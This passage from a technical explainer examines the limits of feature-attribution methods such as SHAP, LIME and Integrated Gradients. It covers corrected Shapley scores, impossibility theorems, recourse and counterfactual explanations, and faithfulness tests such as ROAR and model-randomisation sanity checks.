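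In this line of work, scores count as misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score or a relevant one gets zero. This definition includes some fairly harmless cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) discusses a function that returns 1 if the first feature is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. For the input (0, 0, 1) it returns 0, because the first feature is 0, and the other two can't change that. The features' exact scores are −0.417, −0.042 and +0.083. The last two should be zero by the logical standard, but a reader who looks only at the largest score in absolute value still finds the right feature. A reversed ranking, as in the two-feature example, is much more serious.

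### How general are the failures?

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that the failures can occur in Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, with any number of features above a minimum of two or three. The failures are therefore not limited to very small models, but the proof does not show how often they occur in models that people use.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* reports that in a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%). The same happened for 82 of 486 inputs (about 17%) in a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, and for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested in classifiers built from five public datasets.

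However, the 19.7% is a share of all 768 possible combinations of the first tree's nine features, with each combination treated as equally likely. Some of those combinations may never occur, and the share among real patients could be higher or lower.

The meningitis tree gives one example of such a reversal. It predicts the disease for a patient who is older than five, lives in a rural area, is not vomiting and has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. Age and area are sufficient for this prediction, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant to this prediction, yet their absence gets a score of −0.143, about three times the size of the +0.045 for area and for vomiting. The score is negative because the tree predicts meningitis for everyone who has petechiae, and learning that a patient has none therefore lowers the average prediction.

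The failures also occur in models that do not jump between a few values. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with real-valued features in which *x₁* guarantees the output but scores 0, while *x₂* scores 0.5. They describe another whose output changes continuously and never faster than a fixed rate, and cite earlier work that extends the result to smooth functions. For numerical outputs, the analyst has to choose how far apart two outputs can be and still count as the same.

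### Corrected scores from a different game

The same researchers would keep Shapley values but change the value function, which they blame for the problem. SHAP defines it as an average output. In their version, *v(S)* is 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a coalition either wins or loses and a voter's power depends on how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If features are added one at a time, a feature's corrected score is the share of possible orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient.

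In the two-feature example, the corrected scores are 1 for *x₁* and 0 for *x₂*. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works for categories that have no numerical values, because it checks only whether the output stays the same.

However, the corrected scores do not show the direction or size of an effect, because they are never negative and always add up to 1. For the sentiment model from the earlier sections, SHAP gives −0.45 to "not" and +0.15 to "good". If the output has to stay at exactly 0.2, both words are necessary and each gets a corrected score of 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.15, an output of 0.3 counts as the same as 0.2, so "not" is sufficient by itself and gets a score of 1, while "good" gets 0. The analyst's choice of tolerance therefore determines whether "good" counts as relevant, much as the choice of baseline affects a SHAP score.

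*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant, like computing exact SHAP scores, is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. A score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones is therefore unlikely to have a fast general algorithm.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, avoid this difficulty with a tool called nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only against a sample of data. A set of features counts as sufficient if every row in the sample that matches the input on those features also has the same prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. The tool then estimates the scores using random orders of the features. The tests used enough orders to bring a score within 0.0015 of its exact value with 98.5% probability.

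This margin covers only the random orders, not gaps in the sample. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. In the two-feature example, if the sample lacks the row (0, 1), every remaining row with *x₂* = 1 has an output of 1, so *x₂* also appears sufficient. Both features then get a score of 0.5, although *x₂* is irrelevant. In a table with many columns, most combinations of values are missing from any sample.

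Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how much the two methods' top five features overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The average was 0.84 on a dataset with four flower measurements, between 0.5 and 0.7 on two datasets with six features, and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, which is too strong for the smallest datasets. On the digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281, but SHAP was faster on small tables.

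The comparison shows that the two methods often select different features, but it does not show which selection is more useful. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rely on SHAP.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) instead builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets, for example by counting how many of them contain a feature. In the meningitis case, age would rank first because it belongs to both sets. These scores differ from Shapley values, which also depend on non-minimal sets.

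### Average output and relevance are different questions

The best defense of SHAP is that its scores correctly describe average outputs, and that relevance is a different question. By that standard, the +0.25 for *x₂* is right, because someone who does not know *x₁* should raise their estimate of the output on learning that *x₂* is 1. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat choosing a value function as choosing which question to answer.

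Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They say they would be mystified if a score could give a decisive feature zero without misleading its users. They also quote a claim from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 paper that any effect a feature has on the output shows up in its score. The two-feature example refutes that claim, because the effects of *x₁* cancel. However, it does not violate Shapley's dummy requirement, because *x₂* changes the output whenever *x₁* is 0, so its score need not be zero.

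Relevance can also mislead someone who wants to know about typical effects. Suppose *x₁* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and *z* takes 1,000 equally likely values. The model returns *x₁* unless *z* takes one exceptional value, in which case it returns 0. For an input with *x₁* = 1 and any other value of *z*, fixing *x₁* alone does not guarantee the output, because *z* could still take the exceptional value. Guaranteeing the output requires fixing both features, so the corrected scores are 0.5 each. SHAP gives about 0.500 to *x₁* and 0.001 to *z*, which describes the model's usual behaviour much better.

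*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) observes that comparisons between attribution methods are limited by the lack of a ground truth. In these examples, the two sides agree on what the model does but disagree on which summary of it should be called "importance". The reply therefore successfully defends SHAP's arithmetic, but it does not justify the common habit of treating the top of a SHAP ranking as the list of features that decided the case. Anyone who needs that list should check directly which features are sufficient for the model's output.

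### A useful feature that is unrelated to the outcome

A feature can be relevant and have a score that accurately describes the model, yet be unrelated to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the level *y* of a substance in a patient's blood, but its instrument drifts by an amount unrelated to *y*. The reading *x₁* equals *y* plus the drift, and a separate sensor records the drift as *x₂*. The best model is *x₁* − *x₂*, which recovers *y* exactly. Statisticians call *x₂* a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

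The drift is independent of the patient's blood, so *x₂* alone says nothing about *y*. But the model needs it, and a score of zero would misdescribe the model. Suppose *y* and the drift both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a patient with a level of 2 and a drift of 3, the reading is 5 and the SHAP scores are:

| Definition | Score of the reading | Score of the drift | Sum |
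|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| Conditional | +2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |

Each feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from its average. For the conditional scores, the estimated level given only the reading of 5 is 2.5, because half the variation in readings comes from drift. Given only the drift, the estimate stays at 0. Adding the drift first therefore changes the estimate by 0, and adding it after the reading lowers the estimate from 2.5 to 2, a change of −0.5. The drift's conditional score is the average of these two changes, −0.25.

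Drift and the level of the substance are unrelated, so a researcher would be wrong to take the negative score to mean that drift lowers the level. Conditional scores, which Chen and colleagues recommended for learning about the data, reduce drift's score but do not remove it. The corrected scores do not help either. They give each feature 0.5, because neither value guarantees the prediction without the other.

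Training only on features that correlate with the outcome would avoid the misreading but make the model worse. Without the drift as an input, the best prediction from the reading leaves half the variance of *y* unexplained.

### Redundant features in a causal chain

A feature can also receive credit for information that the model already has from other features. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, consider the causal chain *X₁* → *X₂* → *X₃* → *Y*, where *Y* is the outcome. Each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1, and *X₁* also has variance 1. Once *X₃* is known, *X₁* and *X₂* add nothing to a prediction of *Y*.

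Zheng and Raskutti compute global Shapley values, which divide the explained variance of *Y* among the features instead of dividing a single prediction:

| | *X₁* | *X₂* | *X₃* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance added when the other two are known | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

The redundant features get positive values because they are informative in the orders where they come before *X₃*. An analyst who keeps every feature with a positive value would keep all three, although *X₃* alone predicts just as well.

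To choose features, Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1 in this case. Their method relies on a condition they call null monotonicity, which says that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features must also add nothing to any larger set containing those features. The drift sensor breaks this condition because it adds nothing by itself but explains half the variance once the reading is known. Its minimum would be zero, so the method would discard a feature that the model needs. Their derivation of the condition assumes that the outcome does not influence any feature, but in the laboratory the patient's level influences the reading.

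A feature can also be redundant for prediction and still affect the outcome. Raising *X₁* by one unit raises *X₂*, *X₃* and *Y* by one unit each, so all three features have the same total effect on *Y*. But the best model with access to all three uses only *X₃*, so its marginal SHAP scores for *X₁* and *X₂* are zero. Someone using these scores to look for ways to influence *Y* could wrongly dismiss *X₁* and *X₂*.

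### When a score supports a claim about causes

A slide presentation by Bucur (2025) compares two causal structures to show why SHAP scores cannot identify causes. In the chain, *X₁* influences *X₂*, which influences *Y*. In the fork, *X₂* influences both *X₁* and *Y*, so changing *X₁* does not affect *Y*. Both structures can produce the same data and therefore the same model.

Suppose the model returns *X₂*, both features have an average of 0, and the best estimate of *X₂* from *X₁* is 0.8 times *X₁*. If both features equal 1, the conditional scores are 0.4 for *X₁* and 0.6 for *X₂*, and the marginal scores are 0 and 1. Both sets of scores are the same for the chain and the fork, even though raising *X₁* by one unit raises *Y* by 0.8 in the chain and has no effect on *Y* in the fork. Causal Shapley values would differ between the two, but only because the analyst supplies the causal structure.

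As Janzing and colleagues argued, a marginal score supports a causal claim about the model's output. Sarpong and Commey note that we can extend this claim to the real-world outcome only if we assume that the features can change independently of one another. This assumption is false for the chain, where changing *X₁* also changes *X₂*.

A claim about the outcome therefore needs evidence beyond the score. The analyst has to rule out the possibility that something missing from the model influences both the feature and the outcome. The model must also exclude other features that are effects of the outcome, such as the laboratory reading. If the analyst wants a feature's total effect, the model must also leave out the variables through which that feature affects the outcome.

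In Zheng and Raskutti's chain, a model trained on *X₁* alone meets these conditions. It predicts that *Y* equals *X₁*, so a person's score for *X₁* is the difference between their *X₁* and the average. This is also how much *Y* would change, on average, if someone moved *X₁* from the average to that person's value. In the fork, a model trained on *X₁* alone would also give it a non-zero score, but reading that score as a causal effect would be wrong. An experiment that assigned *X₁* at random could distinguish the chain from the fork, because *Y* would change in response only in the chain.

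## Do the scores tell you what would happen if a feature changed?

Attribution scores don't reliably show how a model's output would change if a feature changed, though many users read them that way. A positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would do nothing. In the previous section's example, changing a feature with a score of exactly zero moved the output from 1 to 1.5. To see how a change affects the output, you can run the model again with the feature changed, though learning how the feature affects the world may take an experiment.

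### A negative score for a feature that raises the output

Suppose a model has a single feature and returns f(x) = 2x² − x. The input is 1, and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The model returns 1 for the input, 2.08 for −0.8 and 0.48 for 0.8, so the baseline average is 1.28. With only one feature, any method that satisfies completeness must give it the whole difference between the output and the baseline average, 1 − 1.28 = −0.28. The score is negative, but the slope of the function at 1 is +3. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 1.32, and lowering x to 0.9 lowers it to 0.72.

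Unlike the slope, which describes what happens near the input, the score compares the input with values far from it. A second model, 1.28 − 0.28x, also returns 1 for the input and averages 1.28 over the baseline, so its score is −0.28 too. But its output falls when x rises. A user who knows the prediction, the baseline average and the score cannot tell which model produced them.

Changing the background can also reverse the sign of a score, as it did for the flat in the wealthy district, but it doesn't change the slope. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. The score of x₂ is −3 if its background values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The slope is −8 in both cases, so raising x₂ would lower the output for this person.

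### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the problem is general in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024). Their theorem covers every method that has two properties, completeness and what they call linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model. For these models, the two properties together fix a feature's score as its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. SHAP with marginal sampling has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on the model's smoothness.

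The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some probability of falling outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a single training example there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. The user sees only the scores and may answer by applying any rule to them, including one that uses a coin toss. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across models whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across models whose output falls. According to the theorem,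 specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. Guessing reaches that maximum, since a coin toss gives 0.5 for each and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0, and the range of interest 0.9 to 1.1. In that range, model A returns x and model B returns 2 − x, so A rises, B falls, and both return 1 for the input. Between 0 and 0.9, each model follows a straight line that starts at the same value *v*. Changing *v* doesn't affect either model's behaviour near the input, but it changes the baseline output, so both models have a score of 1 − *v*. If *v* is 1, both scores are 0, and if *v* is −4, both are 5. A rule based only on the score must give the answer "falls" with the same probability *p* for both models. It is right about A with probability 1 − *p* and about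 B with probability *p*, which add up to 1.

The same construction works for other pairs of behaviours, such as "no effect" and "strong effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of survival. The theorem shows only that the scores could not guarantee this conclusion, not that it was wrong.

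### What the theorem does and does not rule out

This is a worst-case result, so a rule fails the test if it fails for a single model in the class, even one that no training procedure would produce. A user who knows something about the model besides its scores, such as that it is linear, may do much better than chance. The proof is also limited to marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work.

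The theorem assumes that scores satisfy both completeness and linearity, and shows how little a user can infer from such scores. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist", but SHAP has both.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports the theorem correctly and adds evidence that completeness is a poor guide to usefulness. In one language model, the scores did not add up as completeness requires, but their ranking of the inputs still beat random rankings for 91% of targets in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test.

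A method without these two properties can still be unreliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of a language model, is neither complete nor linear, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change anything it computes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but whether its scores predict the effect of a change has to be tested experimentally.

A later result is similar but doesn't assume completeness or linearity. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone does not. SHAP scores rule out nothing for decision trees of unlimited depth. Given any tree with the same prediction and any finite sample of other inputs, some tree gives the same outputs on that sample and also has the observed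 scores. Explaining a thousand inputs instead of one doesn't help. SHAP scores become informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients do once the user knows a limit on how fast they can change.

This standard is strict because it counts only what an explanation excludes with certainty. An explanation that fails it can still be a useful hint for someone looking for bugs, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. The standard is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even a single pattern, which may be far too little to answer a practical question.

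### How often does the sign mislead?

Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether the worst case is rare, using a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x, where *n* is at least 2 and *a* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The opening example has *n* = 2 and *a* = 2. They set the input to 1 and used baselines for which *x* averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. The score and the slope then have opposite signs more than a quarter but less than half of the time.

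With the baseline from the opening example, the score is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. A user who went by the sign of the score would therefore be right 69% of the time, but a user who always answered "falls" without looking at the score would be right almost exactly as often.

The researchers also ran experiments on real data. They trained ten neural networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets, five of tables (on subjects such as wine, credit and chess) and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the model on 20 of these altered copies. From the outputs, they determined whether raising or lowering the feature led to a higher output on average (the recourse question) and whether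 the output was unusually sensitive to the feature (the question about spurious features). They then tested how well the scores predicted these answers.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

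The LIME results may not apply to the library's default for tables, because the researchers' version drew its copies from a narrow region around the input and the default does not. For images, each feature was a single pixel, so the tests provide little evidence about larger patches.

The recourse test also put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. It predicted a rise whenever the score exceeded some threshold, without checking whether the feature was above or below its average. That rule fails even for the linear house-price model from earlier sections, where the flat's area of 80 square metres scores −40,000 dollars although more space would raise the price. A user who knows that the model is linear can divide the score by the distance from the average, −20 square metres, to recover the slope of 2,000 dollars per square metre. This may partly explain why Integrated Gradients generally did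 better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score then matches that of the slope. The experiments are strong evidence against a common way of reading scores, which Bilodeau and colleagues also found in published work, but they do not test every way of reading them.

### Where the inference works

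For linear models, a user can work out the effect of a change from the scores of any method in these experiments. For very small changes, the gradient is enough in any model that has one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes, a rule based on the gradient always distinguishes a model that reacts to a feature from one that hardly does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even for changes this small, because their scores still depend on a baseline far from the input. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and most people who want to change a decision have larger changes in mind.

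SHAP also gives the right answer for additive models, in which each feature has its own effect regardless of the others. If age has a SHAP score of −0.2 for one person and 0 for an older person in such a model, raising the first person's age to match would raise the output by exactly 0.2. A dependence plot for an additive model therefore shows the effect of changing the feature.

With interactions, the plot can point the wrong way. Imagine a model of heart disease with two features, age and chest pain during exercise (angina). For patients without angina, the predicted risk is 0.1 if they are younger and 0.6 if they are older. For patients with angina, it is 0.5 if they are younger and 0.4 if they are older. If all four groups are equally common, the average is 0.4, and the patients with angina get these scores:

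| Patient with angina | Predicted risk | Score for age | Score for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0.5 | −0.025 | +0.125 |
| Older | 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.025 |

The older patient's score for age is 0.05 higher than the younger patient's, but the older patient's predicted risk is 0.1 lower because the score for angina is 0.15 lower. A plot of the age scores alone would suggest that the risk rises with age.

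Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found such a case in a model of heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the scores for age seemed to rise with age. But when the researchers changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. They propose that whoever supplies a SHAP plot should also vary the feature for each of the neighbours and draw a band around the scores showing the largest and smallest resulting changes. A doctor can read the plot as the effect of a change only if the band is narrow.

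### Recourse for a refused applicant

People refused a loan want to know what they could change to be accepted. Knowing the direction of a feature's effect is not enough to give this advice, called recourse, because the applicant must be able to change the feature, and the change must be large enough to reverse the decision.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether people could reverse a model's decision by changing one of the top four features in an explanation. For a logistic regression trained on home-equity loan data, changing any one of the four features alone would not have reversed the applicant's refusal in 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations.

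Even a perfect list of single features would have helped only 41.0% of the refused applicants, because 22.2% could not reverse the decision in any way and 36.8% had to change at least two features together. SHAP's lists helped 22.7% and LIME's 7.3%. Leaving out the features that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7%. The lists fell short because the scores contain no information about which changes are possible or how far the applicant is from approval. The impossibility theorem does not explain these results, because it does not apply to a model as simple as a logistic regression.

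Cheon and colleagues propose running the model on the changes a person could make. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to that feature that lead to approval. In their example, an applicant is 24 years old and has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0. So if a feature has a positive score, at least one possible change to it would lead to approval.

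Even when changing a feature can get an applicant approved, suggesting that change can be bad advice if the applicant doesn't know how far or in which direction to go. In a boosted-tree model of credit risk, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and, if nothing else changed, would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. A lender that finds such cases should probably treat them as faults in the model rather than as useful advice.

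### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, for example "with $10,000 more in savings, you would have received the loan". *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines it as a set of inputs that alters the decision if all of them are changed, but not if only some are. The paper argues that attribution scores cannot replace counterfactual explanations, because the scores explain a model's prediction, not the decision based on it.

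Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 0.10 and an applicant's is 0.30, with scores of +0.12 for debts and +0.08 for income. If the effects are additive, bringing the debts to the baseline level would lower the risk to 0.18, and doing the same for income would lower it to 0.22. The changes needed for approval depend on the bank's limit, even though the scores stay the same. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.25, either change is enough. If the limit is 0.20, only the change in debts is enough, and if it is 0.15, the applicant needs both.

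Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running it once, but that run confirms the result for only one set of feature values. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old to raise an account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. Saving the money takes two years, and the explanation doesn't guarantee that the model would approve a 34-year-old with that balance, or one with 15,000 dollars. Günther and colleagues therefore want lenders to state the range in which the advice holds. For one decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to save 100 marks remained valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant didn't open a checking account.

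### Why recourse has to jump

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can produce scores that always point towards a successful change and also vary smoothly. Without smooth variation, similar people may get different advice.

The function x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2 in either direction. If *x* is below −0.75, only decreasing it works. If *x* is above 0.75, only increasing it works, and in between, either works. For its sign to show which way to move, the score must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it varies smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives no direction, even though moving either way would work there.

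Fokkema and colleagues built a practical version of this problem, an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, whichever is lighter. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that gave no useful indication of what to change, even though darkening the background would have been enough to get the picture accepted.

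Counterfactual explanations always identify a change that works if one is within reach, so their advice must sometimes change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Two nearly identical applicants may get opposite advice because each is slightly closer to a different solution. Fokkema and colleagues consider recourse more important than smoothness, and suggest listing all the directions that work instead of choosing one. The two goals don't conflict if the inputs that lead to approval form a region without dents or holes, as in a linear classifier, because there is always a single nearest solution.

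Unlike the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies at any input, theirs concerns only places where the best direction switches. But it covers every attribution method, including those that are not complete.

### Running the model on the change

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model to answer it. In the opening example, running the model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to show that the output rises with x. In their experiments, answering a recourse question correctly took 20 runs per feature, whereas estimating the SHAP scores of one input in the tabular data used 500 samples of feature subsets and 100 background samples, or about 50,000 runs if every subset is combined with every background sample.

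A finite number of runs can guarantee an answer only if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and a user wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01 when the feature rises by up to 0.05. Five evenly spaced runs will detect it, because a peak of that height is too wide to fit between them. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a comparable effect with a probability above 90%. The output of a forest of decision trees changes in jumps, so no such limit applies, and a user without access to the splits could miss a narrow range in which the decision changes.

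Changing only one number in a run can also produce a profile of someone who could not exist. For example, someone who has held an account for three more years is also three years older. Cheon and colleagues therefore let the analyst specify such links before the search, so the model receives both changes at once.

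## How can an explanation be checked against the model?

No single test can prove that an explanation is faithful, because researchers rarely know which features a model really uses. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers did know, they would not need to estimate it. The available tests are therefore indirect. Researchers remove high-scoring features, scramble the model, build tasks whose answer they know in advance, or compare heatmaps with experts' outlines. Any of these tests can pass a poor explanation or fail a faithful one.

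### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from an input, highest score first, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

Suppose a network gives an image a class score of 0.9, and the software divides the image into four patches. Each method ranks the patches from most to least important, and the patches are blanked out one after another in that order. The score falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the first method's ranking, and to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 with the second's. The average of the five scores, including the original 0.9, is 0.34 for the first method and 0.56 for the second. The lower average means that the first method was better at finding the patches that the score depends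 on.

The test can mislead because the network has probably never seen a photograph with blank patches. Its output may fall because the image looks strange, even if the missing patches were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect using a ResNet-50, a common image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ImageNet test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost by the original network came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

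Deletion tests also favour methods that define a removed feature in the same way as the test, which is why marginal scores did so well in the loan test by Chen and colleagues.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. The analyst scores every pixel in the training and test images and replaces the highest-scoring share with the average colour. The analyst then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A good method should give the highest scores to the pixels that carry the information, so the new network should do badly without them.

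They applied the test to 18 methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each setting. For comparison, they included a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model at all. They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-scored pixels, in which higher accuracy is better. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy without the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% (higher is better) |
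|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |

In the removal test, three well-known methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them almost reverses the ranking. Hooker and colleagues consider that version less informative because most methods get similar results, but a method that found the most informative pixels should do well in both. The results may conflict because the retrained network can also learn from the pattern of blanked pixels, which may trace the object's outline.

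Hooker and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, but two smaller studies tested some of these tools on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Grad-CAM was among the best of eight methods in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), and it also did well in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). But with Deep SHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

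Grad-CAM may owe part of its success to its smooth heatmaps. In the 2021 study, blurring another method's maps raised that method to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that this is a general problem. Processing attribution maps without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR results. Blurrier maps tended to do better on all three datasets, and also in ROAD, a variant of the test.

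A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the original model after removing anything. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to one particular model. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows the difference. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label, and they tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 without retraining, but when they retrained, it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

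But all 16 features also contained the same random disturbance. A least-squares model, the kind they used, generally gives the 12 features some weight to cancel that disturbance in the other four, just as the model in the earlier laboratory example used the drift sensor. The original model therefore did depend on the 12 features, as the deletion test indicated. ROAR's result was correct as a description of the data.

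Redundant features can also mask each other's importance, as they do in permutation importance, because a retrained model can switch from one to the other. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last redundant one is gone. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. The 2019 study needed 120 training runs for its eight methods, too many to repeat on ImageNet.

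### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all. An edge detector uses only the image, but it can produce a convincing picture of what a network might have noticed. To catch such explanations, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. For the image classifier Inception v3, this took 17 stages.

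A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

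The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the maps are compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, so the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure. By SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity between images, its heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the failing methods.

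Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. Methods that use only a model's outputs are very unlikely to fail a test that scrambles the model's weights, because scrambling changes the outputs from which these methods compute their scores.

### Can a good explanation fail the scrambling test?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that pure noise gets excellent results in this test. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so it is close to zero for two maps of independent random noise, and a score near zero counts as a clear pass. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

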